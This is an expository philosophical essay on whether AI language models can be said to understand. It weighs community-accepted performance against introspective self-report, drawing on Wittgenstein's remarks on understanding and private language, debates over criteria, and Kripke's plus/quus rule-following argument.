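# Judging whether an AI system understands: community standards and introspection

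## What is in dispute when we ask whether a machine understands

People credit someone with understanding when that person has grasped a word, a language, an argument or a field of study. Whether to credit machines with it too became a live dispute when large language models arrived. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on feedback from people or automated checks. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a survey of natural-language processing researchers on the claim that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

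The systems have improved enormously since then, but the dispute continues. One reason, according to Nguyen (2026) in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is that the parties often disagree less about the facts than about what understanding requires. In one tradition, which draws mostly on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the criterion is performance that other people can check and that a community accepts as correct. In another, the criterion is first-person, either the experience of understanding or the subject's own report of it. Both can sound obviously right, partly because "understand" covers so many things.

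### The system and the target

In their review *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues phrase the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is what it does or does not understand. The question isn't definite until both S and T are specified.

Someone can understand a word well enough for some purposes but not others. By one simple test, she understands "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different settings. But a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" correctly because, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), her community has experts who can tell them apart. She understands the word well enough to repeat that elms are dying of a disease, but not well enough to find one in a wood.

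Understanding a language demands more, since a speaker has to understand sentences she has never met. It also raises an old disagreement about whether to explain meaning or understanding first. Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an influential school that treats questions about meaning as essentially questions about understanding. Its opponents explain meaning first, perhaps through truth or inference, and then explain understanding as recovering that meaning correctly.

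A student may confirm that every line of a proof follows from the ones before and still have no idea why the theorem is true or which step would fail if he dropped an assumption. Although he can follow the proof, his teacher may reasonably deny that he understands it.

Understanding a subject is different from understanding a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with plain knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, but understanding quantum mechanics or the American Civil War means grasping how its many parts connect. Philosophers who study this kind of understanding mostly write about the natural world and other people, and seldom about words, whereas Wittgenstein's best-known examples are words and rules. An argument that works for words therefore needs a separate defence before anyone applies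 it to physics.

S needs the same care. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- A base system is a technique or architecture, such as language models as a class. The human parallel is our species.
- A trained system is one particular model whose training has finished, comparable to the graduates of a particular language school.
- An embedded system is a trained model with resources it can draw on during use, such as the internet or a person's step-by-step prompting. Graduates with pencil and paper are the parallel.
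- A distributed system is the model and its resources taken together as one unit, much as we might ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

Suppose a model solves logic problems only when a person leads it through them. On any account that judges understanding by performance, the trained system does not understand such problems. The embedded system perhaps does, with help. The model and the person together certainly solve the problems, though the person may supply all the understanding. Commercial products make it harder to choose which system to judge, because a single product can send different queries to different models under one name.

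Claims about understanding are also hard to settle when the target, T, is broad. Nguyen writes of "jagged intelligence" and cites systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems but also say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Specific examples like this soon go out of date, but as long as abilities are uneven in this way, there will be good evidence for both "it understands mathematics" and "it does not understand mathematics", so it is sensible to choose a narrower T.

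### Criterion and symptom

Even with S and T fixed, people can disagree about what would count in favour of a yes. Wittgenstein's Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, distinguishes criteria from symptoms. His example is angina, meaning an infection of the throat and not the heart condition. Suppose medical science defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding that bacillus in a man's blood then meets the criterion for angina, so saying that he has angina restates the definition. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, something that experience has shown to go along with the disease, so the claim that everyone with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis and may be false.

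Wittgenstein did not think that criteria could always be distinguished from symptoms. Most people, if asked which phenomenon was which, could answer only by deciding on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding, and he saw no great harm in that.

His other example, toothache, works less like a definition. We learn to use "he has toothache" partly from cases in which someone holds his cheek. If we later noticed that a red patch tended to appear on the cheek as well, the patch would be a symptom, whereas holding the cheek is part of what we learned when we learned the word. But people sometimes hold their cheeks without having toothache, and stoics with toothache may not hold theirs. A criterion of this sort gives grounds for applying a word, by virtue of the word's meaning, but those grounds can mislead. Philosophers still argue over how much a criterion establishes.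 Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* gives the angina case its own chapter and then turns to the debate that followed Wittgenstein. The weaker sense is the relevant one for understanding, because nobody has found anything that defines understanding the way the bacillus defines angina.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between constitutive claims, which state what understanding consists in, and evidential claims, which state what is a good sign of it. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on the test scores of two programs, one of them a mere look-up table, but disagree about which program understands better. Running the same test again would not settle their disagreement, because one scientist takes the score to be at least part of understanding, while the other takes it to be indirect evidence of something inside the program.

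Every symptom of a thing is evidence for it, but a criterion for a thing need not be what the thing consists in. Holding one's cheek is a criterion for toothache, for example, but it is not what toothache is. So someone can claim that correct use is the criterion for understanding a word without claiming that understanding is nothing more than correct use. The distinction matters because some standard objections to judging by performance count against only the second claim.

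Evidential claims about machines have their own weakness, because they rest on experience with people. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Examiners trust a high score because human candidates who earn one tend to know the law and be able to apply it to new cases. Chen and colleagues warn that such assumptions may not hold for machines.

High test scores can be misleading. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted a given argument. Mitchell and Krakauer recount that researchers then discovered that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the researchers altered the test to remove those cues, BERT's performance fell to little better than guessing. Humans who take the test do not normally notice such cues, so nobody had reason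 to suspect the scores beforehand.

### Four places to look

Chen and colleagues use these distinctions to build a framework with two core accounts of understanding and two optional requirements that can be added to either.

On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or processes. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a recent version, in which an agent understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that present deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

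Researchers test whether a network has a model of the world by examining its internals or by working out what map of the world its predictions imply. One network that learned from legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello contained recoverable information about the state of the board. Another, which learned from taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a city with impossible streets. Such evidence can be hard to interpret, and even clear evidence of a model may not establish understanding. If a scan showed that a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he kept misapplying it, few of us would agree that he understood it.

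That worry leads to ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do across a range of cases. A benchmark has a finite set of questions, but researchers who cite one nearly always want to attribute a wider ability to the system, such as reasoning in general. The main difficulty for this approach is judging how far a score supports the wider claim, which is one reason why people who start from performance end up also examining the system's internal workings.

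One optional requirement for understanding concerns the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. It has never met a second, very similar Alex, but sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says the system understands the first Alex but not the second has to appeal to how it got into that state, because its internals and abilities are the same either way.

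The other requirement concerns experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet felt love, not that she misuses the word. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following instructions he does not understand, is persuasive partly because of the same idea. Chen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that experience may be needed to produce some kinds of understanding without being what that understanding consists of. Perhaps only someone who has loved can form the right internal model of love. They add that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, which makes the requirement difficult to apply to a machine.

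Their four hypothetical scientists debate whether an AI system understands anxiety without stating which account of understanding each is using. One cites the system's internal layers, another its benchmark scores, another its training history, and the fourth its experience or lack of it. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether such a system should treat patients.

### Where the community and the first person fit

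Chen and colleagues place Wittgenstein among the forerunners of the ability-based account. If the meaning of a word is its use, then to understand the word is to be able to use it appropriately, regardless of what is in the head. This is a fair place to put him, but it leaves open who decides what counts as appropriate. A record of a system's behavior does not show which uses are correct, so someone has to judge them. In AI research, whoever wrote the answer key makes that judgment.

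A community standard is the set of ways of performing, explaining and correcting that a group accepts as showing understanding of something. Applying one means asking who accepts a performance, as well as whether the system can produce it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Wittgenstein's ideas to language models, argues that correctness is settled by publicly accessible criteria that shared practice has stabilised over time, and that inspecting internal states cannot settle it. The paper also draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who ties understanding to accountability. On his account, speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and has a right to claim.

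Accountability is a standing among other people, and ability alone doesn't confer it. A fourteen-year-old may drive as well as her father without being answerable on the road as he is. On Brandom's view, then, two systems with exactly the same abilities could differ in understanding if just one of them had a place in the practice. An ability-based account rules this out. People disagree about whether this result is a discovery about understanding or a reason to reject Brandom's view.

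The introspective criterion is the view that a subject has the final say on whether it understands, or at least knows best. It fits the framework even less well. The name covers three separate claims, and only one of them is about experience, so the criterion is not the same as the requirement about experience, though it looks similar.

One disputed claim is that understanding requires experience, either as part of what understanding is or at least as a necessary condition for it. Philosophers disagree about this. Henk de Regt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theorists often have the feeling without the understanding. But he was arguing about the "aha!" moment, so someone can accept his point and still hold that certain kinds of understanding need conscious imagination.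 For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but feel that she understands this only when she sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn.

Another claim is that the subject knows its own understanding best. This claim is about introspection, which is access to one's own states that outside observers lack. It neither follows from the claim about experience nor supports it. A conscious person can be badly wrong about how well she understands tax law, and a machine without any experience might still have introspective access to facts about its own workings. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding, like knowledge, is not transparent to the person who has it.

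Wittgenstein raised a stranger possibility in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), that when we cannot tell which rule a speaker follows, there may be no further fact that he knows and we do not. Wittgenstein listed three things we might mean by the speaker's rule: the hypothesis that best fits his observed use of a word, the rule he looks up, and the rule he gives when we ask him. He then imagined a man whose use reveals no clear rule and who, when asked, gives an explanation he is ready to withdraw.

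The last claim is a practical one, that other people should go by the subject's report. This requires much more than good introspection. The subject must also be sincere, use the word "understand" as its listeners do, and base the report on what introspection delivers. The last condition is needed because a self-report is any statement a subject makes about its own states, whether or not introspection produced it. One could even reject introspection and still accept the practical claim, because a system's reports had so far matched its test results. The reports would then be indicators of understanding, useful for as long as they continued to match.

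That last possibility matters because the same training produces both a language model's performance and its statements about itself. Developers start with a network that has billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. They give it an enormous quantity of text with part hidden, usually the next word, and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the hidden part better. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases in the text correlate. People wrote most of that text, and in it they often say that they understand something, half understand it, or can no longer follow it. Developers then train the network further to give answers closer to what users want, for instance by having people rate answers and making the better-rated kind more likely. This stage can shape the model's answers about itself as well as its answers about chemistry.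 So when a model produces the sentence "I understand this proof", its training could account for the sentence whether or not introspection played any part. Training on similar proofs could also explain how it produces a correct one.

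## Wittgenstein's case that understanding is not an inner experience

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues against the natural view that a person who says "Now I understand" is reporting an experience she has just had. On that view, she knows best whether the experience was understanding, and everyone else has to guess from what she does next. The book consists of short numbered remarks in which he often debates with an imagined opponent. The argument runs through §§138–155 and resumes in §§179–184, after a long digression about reading that includes some remarks on machines. His main example is a pupil learning to write out series of numbers.

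### Pictures in the mind

Wittgenstein begins with an objection to his own view that the meaning of a word is its use. A word's use extends over years, so how can we seem to understand the word the moment we hear it?

Wittgenstein argues that a picture in the mind can make one use of a word seem natural without determining how we use it. Suppose someone hears the word "cube" and a drawing of a cube comes to mind, but she then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. Her use of the word seems not to fit the picture, but we can easily imagine a method of projection, a way of mapping the drawing onto solid objects, under which the drawing does fit the prism. Even if the method of projection came to mind as well, say as a diagram of two cubes with lines connecting them, it would not settle how to use the word, because she could apply the diagram in more than one way too.

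So two people could have the same picture in mind but use "cube" differently, and we would then deny that the word meant the same to both. Wittgenstein adds that it makes no difference whether the listener imagines the picture or has it on paper in front of her. Nobody would say that the picture on paper is her understanding, and it is hard to see why the same picture in her imagination would be.

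Wittgenstein still gives the mental picture a role. We accept two kinds of criteria for whether a particular method of projection came before someone's mind: the picture she had and the way she applies it over time. They usually agree because people generally apply such a picture in the same way.

### The pupil and the series

The pupil first has to write the numbers from 0 to 9. The teacher writes them out, has him copy them and perhaps guides his hand. What happens next depends on how the pupil reacts. If he writes digits at random, the teaching stops there. If he swaps neighbouring numbers and writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has understood wrongly, though there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. If all goes well, he learns how the digits recur in the units and then in the tens, and at some point he continues by himself.

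Wittgenstein thinks nobody can state how far the pupil must correctly continue the series before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system. His opponent concludes that understanding is a state that produces the correct numbers, rather than the numbers themselves. Wittgenstein suspects that the opponent has in mind something like deriving the series from a formula. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, just as they can the picture of the cube, so we would still have to look at how the pupil applies it.

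The opponent then replies that, in his own case, he surely knows which series he means without checking how much of it he has written. Wittgenstein asks what this knowledge consists in and when the opponent has it. Does he know how to apply the rule day and night, or only while he is thinking of it? Does a chess player know how to play only while making a move, and does she know the whole of chess during each move?

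These questions sound silly because they treat understanding as if it were like pain or excitement. Someone can be depressed all day, or have been in continuous pain since yesterday. She can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to say she had understood it "continuously". In §150 Wittgenstein offers a better comparison when he says that the grammar of "understands" is close to that of "can" or "is able to". By the grammar of a word he means the way we use it, including which questions about it make sense. A woman who can swim still has that ability when she isn't thinking about anything related to water.

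Wittgenstein grants that people who call such an ability a state may mean a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what a person does. He objects to calling this a state of mind, because there should then be two separate criteria for it: what the apparatus does and how it was built or grew. The opponent who claims to know his own understanding directly has not examined how his brain is built. The argument therefore does not refute model-based accounts, but it implies that the evidence for them must come from investigation rather than from a feeling of understanding.

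### "Now I can go on"

Still, understanding sometimes seems to turn up at a definite moment. Someone writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while the pupil watches and looks for the rule. Suddenly he knows how to continue. Wittgenstein describes several things that may have happened:

- The pupil was trying out formulas. When 19 appeared he tried n² + n − 1, and the next number confirmed it.
- He felt tense and had all sorts of vague thoughts. Then he asked himself what the differences were, found 4, 6, 8, 10, and said that he could go on.
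- He recognised the series and continued it as easily as he would have continued 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- He said nothing and simply continued, perhaps with a feeling of "that's easy", like the quick breath of someone who is slightly startled.
- Nothing at all occurred to him. He just said "Now I know how to go on", perhaps with relief, and did so without using the formula.

In each case the pupil can write 41 next, and in ordinary circumstances we would say that he understands. None of the events occurs in every case, so none is necessary for understanding.

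No such experience is sufficient for understanding either. The formula might occur to a pupil who has seen it in a textbook but has no idea how to put numbers into it. Feelings of understanding can also mislead. Wittgenstein imagines a man who always seems to be on the point of understanding, and who exclaims "Now I have it!" but can never justify it in practice. Another man points at the sky, utters unintelligible words and explains that they mean "Thank heaven, it'll soon stop raining." He later admits that the sentence was nonsense, although it had felt like one in a language he knew. Conversely, a drug might make a fluent reader feel that she is reciting an unfamiliar page from memory while she reads it correctly. Few of us would take that feeling as proof that she was not reading.

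The argument has five steps:

1. Whatever comes to the pupil's mind when he says "Now I can go on", whether a formula, a picture or a feeling, could also come to the mind of someone who cannot go on.
2. The pupil could understand the series without any particular one of these things coming to mind.
3. Even if some event did occur in every case of understanding, we would need a reason to call it the understanding and not just something that goes along with it.
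4. When we judge whether the pupil was right to say "Now I can go on", we go by the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used formulas before, and by how he continues.
5. So his understanding is not an event that he experiences, and "Now I understand" does not describe one.

The claim that no experience is sufficient for understanding has good support, because the point about the cube applies to anything a person could have in mind and then apply. A bare feeling gives even less guidance, since it does not favour 41 over any other number. The claim that no experience is necessary is weaker, because it depends on imagined cases, and an opponent can always say that the pupil whose mind seemed empty had a fleeting experience without noticing it.

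Even if psychologists did find such an experience in every pupil who understood, it would be only a symptom of understanding, because they would first have had to use performance to identify the pupils who understood. The opponent could answer that performance only helps us find the experience, which is what understanding really is, just as people recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists discovered its composition. But when a liquid looks like water and has the wrong chemistry, we go by the chemistry and say it is not water, whereas if a pupil has the experience but cannot continue the series, we go by the performance and say the pupil does not understand.

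Wittgenstein suggests in §180 that we might call the pupil's words "Now I can go on" a signal rather than a description of an experience, and that we judge whether he used it rightly by what he goes on to do. Later he compares the exclamation to a "glad start", an instinctive sound. The pupil says it without evidence, rather than reasoning that experiences like this one have usually led to success, and it can still be wrong.

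If someone says he knows how to go on and then fails, his failure does not always show that the claim was wrong. If an unforeseen interruption stops him, we may say that he did know how to go on when he said so. If he simply gets stuck, he has no such excuse.

### The diary, the beetle and outward criteria

The opponent might give up the ordinary word "understand" and insist that he can still name the experience for himself. Wittgenstein's remarks on private language (§§243–271) are relevant to this reply. They mostly concern sensations such as pain, which Wittgenstein readily calls mental processes, so they supplement the argument about the pupil rather than simply continue it.

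The words of a private language, in Wittgenstein's sense, refer to things that only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand it. A secret code or the language of a last surviving speaker doesn't qualify, because other people could learn it. Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on every day he has it. The man cannot define the sign in words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, as if pointing to it inwardly, in order to remember the connection correctly. But he has no criterion for remembering it correctly. If today's sensation seems to him to be S, he has nothing else to compare that impression with. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here at all.

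The diarist's problem goes beyond the ordinary fallibility of memory, which affects our use of public words too. Two friends may name a tree and the next day both misremember which tree it was, but they can consult a map or recall that they chose the only oak in the wood. The diarist can check his memory only against another memory of the same kind. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

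A critic can reply that every check, even a public one, ends when somebody recognises something and trusts that recognition. If the friends can trust their recognition of an oak, the critic says, the diarist should be able to trust his recognition of S. The best answer is that other people can challenge the friends' recognition and point to further evidence, whereas the diarist has excluded any such challenge. Philosophers still dispute whether this difference is enough to make his sign meaningless.

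The diary example adds to the case of the pupil a reason not to treat the feeling of having understood as proof of understanding. In §269 Wittgenstein mentions criteria for a man's not understanding a word, for his thinking he understands it when he has the meaning wrong, and for his understanding it correctly. A purely private standard would not distinguish the last two cases.

The argument does not prove that people cannot keep diaries of their sensations. If the writer finds that a manometer shows a rise in his blood pressure whenever he writes "S", the sign now has a use. The argument also does not prove that following a rule requires a community's agreement, which is a further thesis Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules.

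In §293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might all contain different things, the contents might keep changing, or a box might be empty. If the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, that use cannot be to name the thing in the box. Likewise, if "understanding" named a private experience, two people could discuss it successfully even if one of them had a quite different experience or none, and the experience would contribute nothing to the word's meaning.

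Wittgenstein concludes only that the object is irrelevant if we treat words for sensations as names of private objects, and he thinks we should not treat them that way. He does not claim that the boxes are empty. When his opponent accuses him of making the sensation a nothing, he answers that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

His best-known statement of the general view is §580: "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." Here he extends the point from pain and understanding to expecting, believing and hoping, the topics of the surrounding remarks. Still, the inner process need not be the behaviour and can occur without it, just as someone can have toothache without holding their cheek. The remark also leaves open who is entitled to judge.

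### Understanding in an instant

People can often say exactly when something made sense to them, and this seems to tell against Wittgenstein. A good example comes from Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is a sum of two squares as well: 65 = 8² + 1². Anyone with school algebra can prove that this always happens, by multiplying out and rearranging:

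(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The proof is correct, but it leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows in one line. According to Avigad, people typically have an "aha" moment when they first see this proof, and even experts get a warm feeling from it.

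Wittgenstein can accept this. A person can acquire an ability at a particular moment without the ability itself being an event. In §182 he asks what criteria we have for saying that an object's weight changed at a certain moment when nobody was weighing it. We can date the change, but nobody thinks weight is an event. Similarly, we may be able to tell from the reader's "aha" when she came to understand.

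We could test whether she understood the proof by asking her to write 325, which is 5 × 65, as a sum of two squares using the same method. She should multiply 2 + i by 8 + i, get 15 + 10i, and answer 15² + 10². If she has only the warm feeling and no idea where to start, she was probably wrong to think she had understood the proof.

### Understanding with nothing to show

A completely paralysed woman could listen to someone explain the series and understand it, yet be unable to write or say the next number. This might seem to show that understanding does not need outward criteria.

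The comparison with "can" answers most of the objection. Wittgenstein notes that "I can walk" may mean that I have time to walk or that my legs are strong enough. The woman can continue the series in the sense that she has worked out how, even though she cannot move a pen. If doctors gave her a way to answer, perhaps by blinking, she would answer correctly. Her case shows that understanding does not consist in actual performance, which is compatible with an ability-based account.

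A harder case is someone who has never been able to express anything and whom nobody has ever taught or corrected. A follower of Wittgenstein may say that we have no grounds for thinking that she understands. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that she does not understand.

In §142 Wittgenstein observes that weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps frequently grew or shrank for no obvious reason, though presumably one odd lump would do no harm. Similarly, the use of the word "understand" may depend on most people, but not everyone, being able to show their understanding. But if this woman understands, something else about her makes that true, presumably the organisation of her brain. Defenders of model-based accounts will ask why the same thing does not make it true of the rest of us, and outward criteria alone do not answer that question.

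### Whether this is behaviourism

Behaviourists hold that talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour, or about dispositions to behave. In §307, Wittgenstein's imagined opponent asks whether Wittgenstein is a behaviourist in disguise who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction. Wittgenstein answers that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a *grammatical* fiction. He does not deny that people remember things or feel pain, but he rejects a picture of how the words work, in which "remembering" names a hidden process that we might one day get to know better. He thinks we go wrong as soon as we talk of mental processes and states and leave their nature undecided.

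Wittgenstein differs from the behaviourist in at least two ways. On a behaviourist translation, "I am in pain" describes how the speaker behaves or is likely to behave. Wittgenstein suggests instead that a child learns to say such words in place of crying, and that the words do not describe the crying. He also holds that whether the same behaviour counts as reading can depend on the circumstances. When a beginner sees a written word and makes roughly the right sound, his teacher denies that he is reading because he may have made it by accident, but she would say that a practised reader who made the same sound was reading.

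A more liberal behaviourist could include the speaker's training and circumstances in the description of behaviour. Wittgenstein's better point against this behaviourist is that the pupil does not observe himself before he says "Now I can go on". Wittgenstein treats this as part of how we use the words. Readers who think it needs further explanation will be tempted to say that the pupil has introspective access to his own understanding, and the reply to the charge of behaviourism does not rule that out.

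### Meeting the criteria without understanding

Suppose the pupil continues the series with 41, 55, 71, and the next day his teacher learns that he had memorised the answer sheet. Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether the pupil met the criteria for understanding without understanding, or never met them.

Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, explains that the usual reading attributes five features to criteria. Recognising that the criteria for a claim are satisfied can give someone knowledge that withstands a sceptic's doubts. Criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and thereby fix its content. There are typically several of them, and whether they are satisfied is always a public matter. Finally, they are defeasible: further information may always reveal that the claim is not justified after all. On this reading, the pupil did meet the criteria, and discovering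 the answer sheet defeated the teacher's claim.

Wright had come to doubt that this notion was Wittgenstein's and that its features were consistent. If a pupil can meet the criteria without understanding, it is unclear how his meeting them can give his teacher knowledge that he understands. If she has access to the fact that would make her claim true, she should check that fact instead of relying on criteria. If she doesn't, it is unclear why she should rely on them. Wright gives the example that if people agreed to treat January snowdrops as grounds for expecting a dry March, their convention would hardly differ from a superstition.

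John McDowell had already proposed a different reading in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982). Applied to the pupil, it implies that he only *seemed* to meet the criteria, since no pupil meets them without understanding. When a pupil does understand, his performance makes the understanding itself plain to the teacher. If he is cheating, she sees only an appearance of understanding and may wrongly believe that he has met the criteria.

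This restores the link with knowledge, but she may be unable to tell the two situations apart at the time. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, a later discussion of McDowell, suggests that this makes his premises inconsistent. The sceptic argues from the fact that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable. McDowell tries to block the inference, but the view he needs to do so appears to conflict with that fact.

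The choice between the two readings makes little difference in the classroom. On both, the teacher relies on the same performances and withdraws her verdict when she finds the answer sheet. Wright argues that requiring only reasonable belief, rather than knowledge, does not remove the difficulty, because anyone who makes a fully justified assertion also expects that later evidence will not overturn it. If the teacher says that the pupil understands the series, she expects him to write 89 after 71. She is entitled to expect this because she has a long record of how children who get this far usually continue, not because of what "understand" means. She would have no such record for an unfamiliar kind of learner.

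### Understanding as a bundle of abilities

So far the ability has been a simple one, continuing a series. Avigad also ties understanding to what someone can do, but he applies the idea to mathematics in general. He cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how, and does not mention Wittgenstein.

One of Avigad's examples is the concept of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and obeys a few rules. The symmetries of a square form a group, for example, because a rotation followed by a flip is another symmetry. A student can know the definition without understanding the concept. If a lecturer says that her student understands it and we ask what she means, Avigad expects the lecturer to list what the student can do: state the definition, come up with groups or recognise them, distinguish different types,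 apply theorems about them, and so on. To say that someone understands the concept is to say that she has abilities like these.

The bundle has no definite boundary and varies with context, since we expect more of an expert than of a student. Avigad accepts this because our ordinary talk about concepts is just as vague. Understanding also comes in degrees, even though a mathematical object either is a group or is not.

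He does not mean to reduce understanding to outward behaviour. He notes that cognitive scientists sometimes contrast ability-based accounts, which characterise cognition by how it shows in behaviour, with representation-based accounts, which aim to describe the mental states that produce the behaviour. He places his own view nearer to the representation-based accounts, but adds that we cannot separate representations from the processes that act on them. He leaves it to other disciplines to explain how a brain, a computer program or a community of mathematicians implements the abilities.

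These two positions fit together because, in his view, abilities have a structure of their own. To add numbers with several digits, a child must be able to add single digits and keep track of place value. He suggests thinking of the larger ability as a specification for methods that use the smaller ones. But he does not want to specify every step. A mathematician may settle a statement about whole numbers by recognising it as an instance of a general result in algebra, and what matters is that she can recognise it, whatever process led her to it.

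A list of abilities explains very little unless it shows how some depend on others. Saying that a student recognises groups because she has the ability to recognise groups explains nothing. But if we know that one ability depends on others, we can predict which mistakes will go together. A child who loses track of place value, for example, should fail at long sums but still add single digits correctly. The teacher can likewise catch the pupil with the answer sheet more reliably by asking him to find the mistake in 1, 5, 11, 20, 29. He should be able to find it if he understands the series, but not if he can only recite what comes after 29.

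Mathematics suits this approach well because people who know it usually agree on whether someone has applied a theorem correctly. Even so, somebody has to decide which abilities count as understanding. A lecturer marking a first-year exam and a researcher looking for a collaborator would both want someone who "understands groups", but they would list very different abilities.

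## The step from public criteria to a community's acceptance

A lecturer who lists what her student must be able to do is using a criterion that other people can check, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to agree with her list or her verdict. Suppose a lighthouse keeper invents a solitaire card game, writes the rules in a notebook and plays it for years. Anyone who read the notebook and watched him could tell whether he had played a hand correctly, but nobody ever has. His play meets a public criterion, although no community has accepted it.

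Requiring that others can check something is therefore weaker than requiring that a community accept it, and Wittgenstein's remarks on the pupil and the diary support only the weaker requirement. The best-known argument for the stronger requirement is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of every formulation. The argument starts from a doubt about whether one person can mean anything by a word, and Kripke brings in the community only to respond to that doubt.

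### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many additions, but only with numbers smaller than 57. There must be some such limit for everyone, since nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to use "plus" as she always had, because she had always meant a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

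x quus y = 5, otherwise

Neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57, so 68 quus 57 is 5. Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum she did before today. She also cannot dismiss quus as a muddle, because it is as well defined as addition (University of Notre Dame lecture notes, 2009).

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but doubts that the speaker ever used "plus" to mean addition. He grants her full knowledge of everything she has done, thought and felt, so Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, denies that the challenge concerns the limits of our knowledge. If someone who knew all the facts about herself could not find one that made "plus" mean addition, there would be no such fact. A suitable fact would have to show both that she meant plus rather than quus and that she *ought* to answer 125.

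Her past answers cannot do this because they fit both functions. She may say that she learned a method for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles, then y marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. But she has only counted small heaps this way. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if either of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles. Any rule she gives for "count" will contain other words that the sceptic can reinterpret.

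A more promising candidate is her dispositions, meaning what she would say if someone asked her, including about sums she has never done. She is disposed to answer 125, which seems to rule out quus. Kripke makes three objections:

- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it matches addition for every pair of numbers she could ever handle and gives 5 for the rest.
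- People can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and gets it right.
- A disposition concerns what she *will* say, and the sceptic asked what she *should* say. Kripke thought that almost all the objections came down to this one.

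The obvious answer to the first objection is that she would give the sum if she had a big enough brain and lived long enough. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, and that she might go mad. Boghossian finds this unconvincing, because physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if gases were ideal. But he also warns that some idealisations prove nothing. For example, a tortoise would overtake a hare under some conditions, but we do not credit the tortoise with that ability. In later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he sided with Kripke, on the grounds that a glass could break on a distant planet and still be the same kind of object, but a woman with a brain the size of the universe would no longer be a finite human being.

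A calculator that displays 125 doesn't settle the matter, because it too can handle only finitely many numbers and its parts can fail. If it displayed 5, we could call that a malfunction only by appealing to what its designer meant it to compute, and the sceptic would ask the designer the same question.

The woman might look inward instead. Suppose that meaning addition has a distinctive feeling, like a particular kind of headache, and that she has it whenever she uses the word "plus". Kripke asks how this would help her decide between 125 and 5. A mental picture would not help either, as Wittgenstein's example of the cube showed. This challenges the introspective criterion more strongly than the familiar complaint that people misjudge their own minds, because it applies even if she observes her experience without error.

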